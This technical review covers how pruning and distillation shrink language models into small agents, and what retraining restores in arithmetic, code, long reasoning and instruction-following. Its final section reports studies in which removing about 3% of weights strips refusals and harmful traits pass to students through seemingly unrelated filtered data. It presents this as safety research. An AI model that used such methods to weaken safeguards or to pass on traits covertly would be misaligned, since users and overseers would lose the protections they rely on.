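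The agent had only two tools to choose from, and it chose the right one in all 40 routing tests. With so few tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The software forced every tool call into a valid format, so the model didn't have to learn the format. Rizeakos and colleagues report that long tool chains and multi-step reasoning remain unreliable. They estimated the time for a full query from separate measurements instead of timing a complete run.

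Pruning made the model only modestly faster. The selected model generated 5% more tokens per second than the original on an NVIDIA Jetson and 7% more on a small industrial computer. The original also fits on both devices at low precision, so the main benefit seems to come from retrieval and training on the manual.

### How small a specialist can be

The amount of training data and the difficulty of the job both limit how far a specialist can shrink. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, measured this for a job that an agent might hand over, sorting financial headlines into 35 types of event. They pruned Qwen3-32B in stages and distilled it from the original after each stage, doubling the number of examples each time:

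| Size relative to teacher | Examples at this stage | Macro F1 | Accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 25,000 | 0.774 | 87.9% | 72.0 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.768 | 88.0% | 51.4 |
| 31% | 100,000 | 0.754 | 87.8% | 37.3 |
| 16% (5.24B) | 200,000 | 0.770 | 88.1% | 25.5 |
| 5% | 400,000 | 0.643 | 86.4% | 25.0 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each event type, so rare types count as much as common ones. Accuracy means agreement with the teacher's labels. With 200,000 examples at the last stage, a student with 16% of the teacher's parameters performed about as well as much larger students. At 5%, performance on rare event types dropped sharply even with twice as much data. A different pruning schedule gave a macro F1 of 0.745 at 10%, so the practical limit for this job is probably between 5% and 10%. The study provides measured curves but no formula for predicting the limit for another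 job.

Pruning to 16% in a single stage gave a macro F1 of only 0.713. However, the staged students also trained on more examples in total, so gradual pruning may not explain the whole difference.

The student's performance also depends on what it learns from. The teacher writes out its reasoning before each label. If an answer had 500 tokens of reasoning and 3 of label, a loss averaged over all tokens would give the label only 0.6% of the weight. Ghita and colleagues therefore average the loss over each part separately and weight the two averages equally. Among students half the teacher's size, those trained on the teacher's probabilities with this loss had the highest macro F1 at every amount of data, and they kept improving as the data grew. This training also restored some of the general knowledge lost in pruning, whereas training on the teacher's probabilities for the labels alone reduced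 it further.

At 16%, general knowledge had fallen to chance, a score of 25 on MMLU. Such a model could sort headlines for an agent but could hardly run the agent itself. How small a model can be also depends on the task. Wang's 4B model, trained on about 11,600 examples, was too small for its task, though more data might have helped.

### Whether dividing the weights makes better agents

There is little evidence that building small agents requires decomposing the large model. Wang, Kang and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues all trained ready-made models on recorded behaviour, without pruning them or using any knowledge of their internal components. Their results show that ordinary distillation alone can produce useful small agents.

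The factory agent gives the most direct evidence for using parts of a model. When Rizeakos and colleagues skipped the joint training of the sub-networks, the judged quality of medium-sized candidates fell from about 0.72 to between 0.44 and 0.50, even though these candidates were also trained on the manual. Joint training therefore helps if one has already decided to prune. But the study didn't compare the pruned agent with a ready-made model of about 2.8 billion parameters trained on the same manual, so it doesn't establish that pruning was the better way to get a small agent.

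The headline study also lacks this comparison, and a ready-made model might well outperform the student there on general ability. In Kovalev and Tikhomirov's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 62 on English MMLU with less than a third as many parameters as the 5.24B student.

Large agents seem to keep most of their ability after decomposition. The compressed 75B Nemotron kept most of its parent model's score on software-fixing tasks, and Deus Experiments reports no loss for its terminal agent. Neither result shows an advantage over training a ready-made model of the same size on the same traces.

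Evidence for the more readable components is weaker still. Circuit distillation made students better at tracking which object is in which box. Agents need this kind of tracking, but Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test those students with tools or on tasks with many steps.

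## What is lost and how much retraining restores

An agent has to write commands, code and calculations, and pruning damages these abilities more than it damages multiple-choice answers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, measured the difference in instruction-tuned models from four families. They removed about a quarter of each model's layers, had the unpruned model answer a large set of general prompts, and fine-tuned the pruned model on those answers. Everything ran on a single 80 GB GPU. With layers chosen by Block Influence, the models kept these shares of their original scores:

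| Model | Classification, seven tests | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Python (HumanEval+) | Python (MBPP+) | Summaries | Average of the four writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% | 42.1% |

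Lucky guesses explain only a little of this gap. After subtracting what guessing would earn, Llama still keeps roughly 84% of its classification score.

The damage also depends on which layers are removed. After retraining, Llama without its last two layers kept 87% of its maths score but only 4% of its summarisation score. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's last layers help turn the stream into words.

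Removing only a few layers does much less damage. With two layers removed by the best rule for each model, Qwen kept 90% of its writing score and Llama kept 86%, and both ran 10–15% faster. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 30% faster.

### Retraining on the task itself

General prompts might be a poor way to restore mathematical ability, so Shrestha and colleagues also retrained three pruned models on GSM8K alone. The unpruned model generated eight solutions to each training problem, and they trained all of the pruned model's weights on about 54,000 of these solutions.

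| Model | Best score after retraining | Unpruned model | Accuracy of the training solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 79.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.2 | 89.4 | 94.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.3 | 46.1 | 42.6 |

Llama and Qwen improved a lot from their scores of 0.9 and 2.1 before retraining, but all three models stayed far below the originals. Wrong solutions in the training data may have lowered Mistral's score but can't explain the other two results.

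Llama scored higher on the same test, 60.1, after training on the general prompts, with the same number of layers removed by the same rule. Training on a broad mixture helped more than training on narrower data, at least for Llama.

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, offer a possible reason. They removed heads and MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and found that the first ability it lost was following instructions. With 30% pruned and no retraining, its score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions, fell from 0.74 to 0.41. With 50% pruned, its knowledge and reasoning scores were still more than half their original values. A model that no longer answers in the expected form will fail a maths test even if it can do the maths. In their short retraining runs, training on general instructions helped slightly more than training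 on maths problems, even on the maths test GSM8K.

### Lost arithmetic and unmatched brackets

Answer format alone can't explain the loss, because some pruned models write fluent, well-organised solutions that contain arithmetic errors. One correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364.

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers to see when such failures appear. In Llama and Qwen, removing certain layers sharply lowered the maths and code scores while the text stayed fluent. When they removed layer 24 of Mistral, the model rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not drop sharply.

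They then tested the basic skills separately. For arithmetic, they asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked whether the right digit was the model's most likely next token, so the model didn't have to write a solution. For brackets, they used 200 Python expressions that lacked only the final closing bracket. Qwen's accuracy was:

| Test | Unpruned | A quarter of layers removed | After retraining |
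|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, next token only | 96% | 37% | 74% |
| Arithmetic, written answer | 80% | 22% | 59% |
| Closing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

Picking at random among the three kinds of bracket would score 33%, so retraining restored little of that skill.

Arithmetic explains only part of the lost maths score, though, and most of the new failures came from reasoning wrongly about the problem. A language model sorted 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the unpruned Qwen and 100 from the retrained one by type of error. The number with a calculation error rose from 15 to 28, while the number with only a logical error went from 67 to 66. But the retrained model got about 71% of all questions wrong, compared with 11% for the original. Per 100 questions, answers with a calculation error therefore rose from about 2 to 20, and answers with only a logical error rose from about 7 to 47.

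### Long reasoning

Reasoning models usually become more accurate when they can think for longer. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested whether this is still true after layers are removed by giving models between 512 and 8,192 tokens to think. Qwen3-8B still benefited from extra thinking after losing one of its 36 layers. After it lost two or three, its accuracy dropped sharply and longer thinking hardly helped. s1.1-7B lost much of the benefit after only one layer was removed.

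Ordinary tests can fail to show how much mathematical reasoning a pruned model has lost. As Wang and colleagues removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was near zero once they had removed 10% of the layers. The pruned models often got stuck rechecking the same case or repeating one line of a proof.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions did not repair this. Even the best version, with all its weights retrained on 10,000 solutions, fell further behind the original model as the thinking limit rose. Wang and colleagues leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would work.

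### Correcting the student's own text

A pruned model trained on correct solutions gets no practice at escaping its own loops. On-policy distillation provides that practice by training the model on its own outputs. *ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, applied this method to pruned Qwen3 models, with the unpruned model as the teacher.

They argue that pruning makes good answers less likely but does not eliminate them. With four of its 36 layers removed, Qwen3-4B solved 49% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 91% within 64 attempts. The unpruned model solved 88% in one attempt. This is good evidence that the pruned model can still produce many of the solutions, although comparing 64 attempts with one favors the pruned model. On HumanEval programming problems, 64 attempts raised its score only from 3% to 20%, compared with 75% for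 the original, so pruning may do more damage to harder skills.

Their loss compares the teacher's distribution $p$ and the student's distribution $q$ with the average of the two:

$$D = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

The student learns almost nothing from this training when it repeats itself. Once a phrase has appeared ten times in a row, both the teacher and the student assign a high probability to an eleventh, so their distributions agree and the loss is close to zero. The average divergence was 0.0014 on repeated text, compared with 0.051 elsewhere. After nine layers were removed, 84% of the 4B model's answers ended in a loop.

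ShortOPD therefore changes the maximum answer length during training:

1. Start with a limit of 2,048 tokens.
2. If more than 45% of recent answers end in loops, move the limit towards 1.15 times the average length before the loop begins, but never below 1,024.
3. If fewer than 20% end in loops and more than 10% run into the limit without looping, raise the limit again.

This cut training time from 11.1 hours with a fixed limit of 2,048 to 8.5 hours, at a cost of about one point in the final score. The following scores, out of 100, average eight writing tasks after the loss of nine layers:

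| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | Best method using fixed texts | ShortOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 75.2 | 5.7 | 30.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 73.8 | 5.2 | 35.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 76.1 | 5.4 | 31.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 77.3 | 5.3 | 35.5 | 53.7 |

ShortOPD restored 56–75% of the original score. The highest figure, for the 4B Thinking model, includes an extra round of maths training. Two more passes through the data raised the 4B Instruct model from 48.5 to 55.4, so it had not finished recovering. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, left the same model near zero because the model almost never answered correctly.

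Retraining restored mainly the skills that its prompts exercised. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the code prompts with others, the 4B model scored 0.6 on HumanEval after retraining, compared with 43.9 when the code prompts were included. Leaving out the maths prompts lowered the GSM8K score from 62.7 to 8.0.

### Why industrial pipelines recover more

Companies report much smaller losses, as with the 75B Nemotron. They have larger retraining budgets, but they also tend to prune differently and start from different models.

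The clearest comparison is between removing layers and narrowing the model. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) used each method to reduce Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 billion parameters. One version kept 16 of the 32 layers. The other kept every layer but narrowed the residual stream and the MLPs. The team then trained both versions by distillation on 94 billion tokens and aligned them by fine-tuning on maths, code and instructions, then training on preferences.

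| Model | GSM8K after distillation | GSM8K after alignment | IFEval after alignment | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 1× |
| Half the layers | 16.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 2.7× |
| Narrower layers | 41.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 1.8× |

The starting model, size and number of distillation tokens were the same, so the difference came from the kind of cut. Removing layers sped the model up more than narrowing it did, but also did more damage. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), an earlier paper in the same series, also recommends narrowing over removing layers for models with up to 15 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen3-4B. A narrowed version recovered to 51.5 and a version with nine layers removed recovered to 48.5, even though the narrowed version had lost slightly more of its parameters.

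Shrestha and colleagues used the half-depth Llama, known as Minitron, to test whether extensive retraining can restore what pruning removes. They fine-tuned the pre-alignment version on general prompts. It scored 23.9 on GSM8K, about half the score of Llama before alignment. Pruning had cut accuracy on the one-digit arithmetic test from 58% to 13%, and it did not recover even after about 94 billion tokens of distillation and the extra fine-tuning.

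They call this evidence suggestive because Minitron differs from their own models in many ways, and they say their experiments do not show that recovery is impossible. The score of 71.1 after alignment supports that caution. Intensive training on maths and instructions brought the half-depth model to 85% of the original's score, although it may have taught the skill again instead of restoring what pruning had damaged.

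Even among narrowed models, the choice of which neurons to remove can greatly affect accuracy after retraining. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used several rules to choose which MLP neurons to remove from Qwen3-8B, made each version about 25% smaller, and gave them all the same recovery training. On three years of AIME problems, the unpruned model averaged 61.4%. The retrained models scored between 12.4% and 41.7% with existing rules, and 48.5% with the rule they proposed.

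Their rule starts from the observation that pruning hurts some predictions far more than others. In each text, the worst-affected fifth of tokens accounted for about 82% of the total KL divergence from the original model. They therefore make a trial cut, measure the damage $d_t$ at each token, and score each neuron $j$ by

$$s_j = \sum_t \frac{d_t}{\sum_{t'} d_{t'}}\; c_{t,j}$$

averaged over the texts, where $c_{t,j}$ is the neuron's contribution at token $t$ under an existing rule. Suppose the damage at three tokens is 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8, which gives weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Neuron A contributes 1, 1 and 0.2, and neuron B contributes 0.2, 0.2 and 1. An ordinary average prefers A, by 0.73 to 0.47. The weighted score prefers B, by 0.92 to 0.28, because B matters at the token that pruning damaged most.

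Jiang and colleagues scored neurons on the teacher's full answers but used only prompts for the older rules, so some of the gain may come from the texts instead of the weights. Instruction-following also got worse in all eight of their comparisons. Even so, a Qwen3-8B that had lost a quarter of its parameters kept about four fifths of its competition score, while the version with two or three layers removed in Wang and colleagues' tests never regained its long reasoning. The recovery training differed too, so the kind of cut may not fully explain these results.

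More retraining data helps less predictably. *TraceNAS* (2026) retrained a pruned Llama 2 on 10, 20 and 50 billion tokens, and its average on common question-answering tests rose from 60.7 to 62.8 and then only to 63.1, compared with 70.2 for the original. When Shrestha and colleagues gave their pruned Qwen ten times as much data, it kept 54% of its GSM8K score instead of 33%, but its MBPP+ and summarisation scores fell, and its average hardly changed. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) reports that extra capacity during recovery training improves writing after pruning.

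Retraining on trillions of tokens seems to change what is lost. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral cut a 24-billion-parameter model to 14, then 8, then 3 billion parameters, distilling from the original after each cut. Mistral trained the models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens.

| Test | 24B original | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
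| Programming (MBPP) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Obscure facts (TriviaQA) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Maths with pictures (MathVista) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

Pruned models that are only lightly retrained keep their knowledge scores but get worse at mathematics. Here, even the smallest model beat the original at written mathematics, so some of that ability must come from new training. Recall of facts, however, fell steadily as the models got smaller. The 3B model has 26 layers, compared with 40 in the 14B version, so a model can lose many layers and still do well at mathematics.

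The effect of the starting model is the hardest to judge. With the same treatment, Llama kept three quarters of its GSM8K score and Gemma only a quarter, but those models differ in size, design and training. Liu and colleagues found that during pretraining, the 24B model was a better teacher than a stronger Mistral model, and an instruction-tuned teacher led to better mathematics results than a base one.

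The evidence therefore most strongly supports the kind of cut as an explanation for better recovery. The amount of retraining also matters, especially when the extra training covers the damaged skills.

### A minimum width for the student

Some losses may be permanent because a small student has no room for everything its teacher represents. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, try to calculate this limit from superposition, which leaves room for more features when each one is rarely active. If each feature is inactive a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, they estimate that one coordinate can hold

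$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

features, a formula from the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. A student of width $d_S$ then has room for $F_S = d_S\,g(\alpha)$ features, rounded down. If the teacher has $F$ features in order of importance, the student's loss should be at least

$$L^* = \sum_{i=F_S+1}^{F} I_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $x_i$ its activation. At $\alpha = 0.99$, each coordinate holds 21.7 features, so a student with 100 coordinates has room for 2,171. If its teacher has 3,000 features, the student must drop the 829 least important.

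The theorem assumes that the features are sparse, that the student keeps the most important ones, and that its width is the main bottleneck. It also treats the student's coordinates as roughly random mixtures of the features. Sarkar and Deka give experimental evidence that the theorem applies to networks with many layers, but they do not prove that it does.

The researchers first tested the formula on 48 set-ups of a tiny one-layer network whose features they knew. Its predicted losses had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured ones, while a version that allowed only one feature per coordinate predicted badly. The paper also mentions systematic overestimates of the loss, which a true lower bound can't produce, so the formula is better read as an estimate.

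For a real model, they used sparse autoencoders to count the features in Pythia-410M. The middle layer had 28,665 features with $\alpha = 0.9924$, which requires a width of about 1,065, slightly more than the model's own 1,024. They then distilled the model into five students with the same number of layers:

| Student width | Features dropped | Predicted loss | Measured KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
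| 128 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The predictions are in different units from the measurements, so Sarkar and Deka fitted a line in which the measured loss is 0.62 plus about 9 times the prediction. The line fits very well, but it is based on only five points, and a simple power law in the width fits slightly better.

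The widest student is the main problem for this interpretation. It has the teacher's width and depth, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly and reach a loss of zero. Its loss of 0.586 therefore can't come from limited capacity. Sarkar and Deka call this 0.586 an architectural baseline, but unfinished training is a likelier cause, because the students trained on only about 490 million tokens, compared with the teacher's 300 billion. Unfinished training probably also explains some of the narrower students' loss. Another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%.

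A simple classifier could tell whether a text was French, legal or medical from the narrowest student's vectors almost as well as from the teacher's. If the theory is right, narrow students lose thousands of fine distinctions before they lose any obvious subject. The theory does not explain the damage from removing layers, because that leaves the width unchanged.

### When two methods meet

Developers often prune a model and also store its weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. Bouriel (2026), in *When compression techniques don’t just add up*, tested whether the separate losses predict the combined one, using

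$$I = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{pruned}} - S_{\text{quantized}} + S_{\text{original}}$$

where each $S$ is a benchmark score. As with Xu and Yu's interactions between Puzzle's replacement pieces, zero means that the losses simply add up. Here a negative value means extra damage.

Bouriel pruned individual weights from small models and also quantized the models, with no retraining. On Falcon3-1B, the combination lowered GSM8K and MMLU scores by 16 to 20 points more than the sum of the two methods' separate effects, and in several set-ups the GSM8K score fell to zero. The extra damage was largest with 20–30% of the weights removed. It faded at 50%, because pruning alone had already brought scores near their minimum and quantization couldn't lower them much further.

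The order of the two steps changed results by only a point or two. Salim and colleagues found a similarly small effect for pruning and distillation, where pruning first was better by less than one point on average.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the combined models scored higher than addition predicted, by about 7 points for Falcon and 12 to 14 for Llama 3.2 1B. Bouriel suggests that moderate compression might help where factual reliability matters. But the damage may simply have removed the misconceptions, and it also removed a great deal of real knowledge.

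### Refusals and inherited traits

The recovery studies above tested mathematics, code and instruction-following, but not whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Two studies from 2024 suggest that pruning's effect on refusals depends on which weights are removed. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang found that moderate pruning of individual weights could make chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues identified the weights that matter for refusals but not for general ability, about 3% of the total. Removing these weights made the models much less safe but left their general ability about the same.

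A rule that ranks neurons by their effect on mathematics or web text could discard such weights without the loss showing in the usual scores. Retraining might not restore the refusals. Zhang and colleagues' results for code and mathematics suggest that the recovery prompts would need to include harmful requests.

Distillation raises the opposite concern, that a student will inherit something its developers don't want. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied models trained to suppress dangerous knowledge. A little fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back, because the weights still contain it. When they trained a randomly initialised student on such a model's outputs, the student learned the safe behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. A student built from the teacher's layers lacks this protection because it starts with many of the same weights.

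A model can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

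Shared starting weights matter for a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change $\Delta$. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

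$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. For example, learning to like owls might raise one of the teacher's weights by 1 and another by 2. If an output about numbers depends equally on both weights, it rises by 3, and a student that imitates it will raise both weights too. With different starting weights, the same change in outputs can require quite different changes in weights, so the guarantee disappears.

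Cloud and colleagues used students with the full architecture and starting weights of their teachers, so their experiments do not cover students built from only some of a teacher's layers. Their proof does not directly apply to such students, because removing layers changes how the outputs respond to the remaining weights. These students could also inherit a trait with the teacher's layers, before any training. To test whether the data alone can transmit the trait, researchers could prune a copy of the model made before the teacher acquired it, then train that copy on the teacher's filtered numbers.
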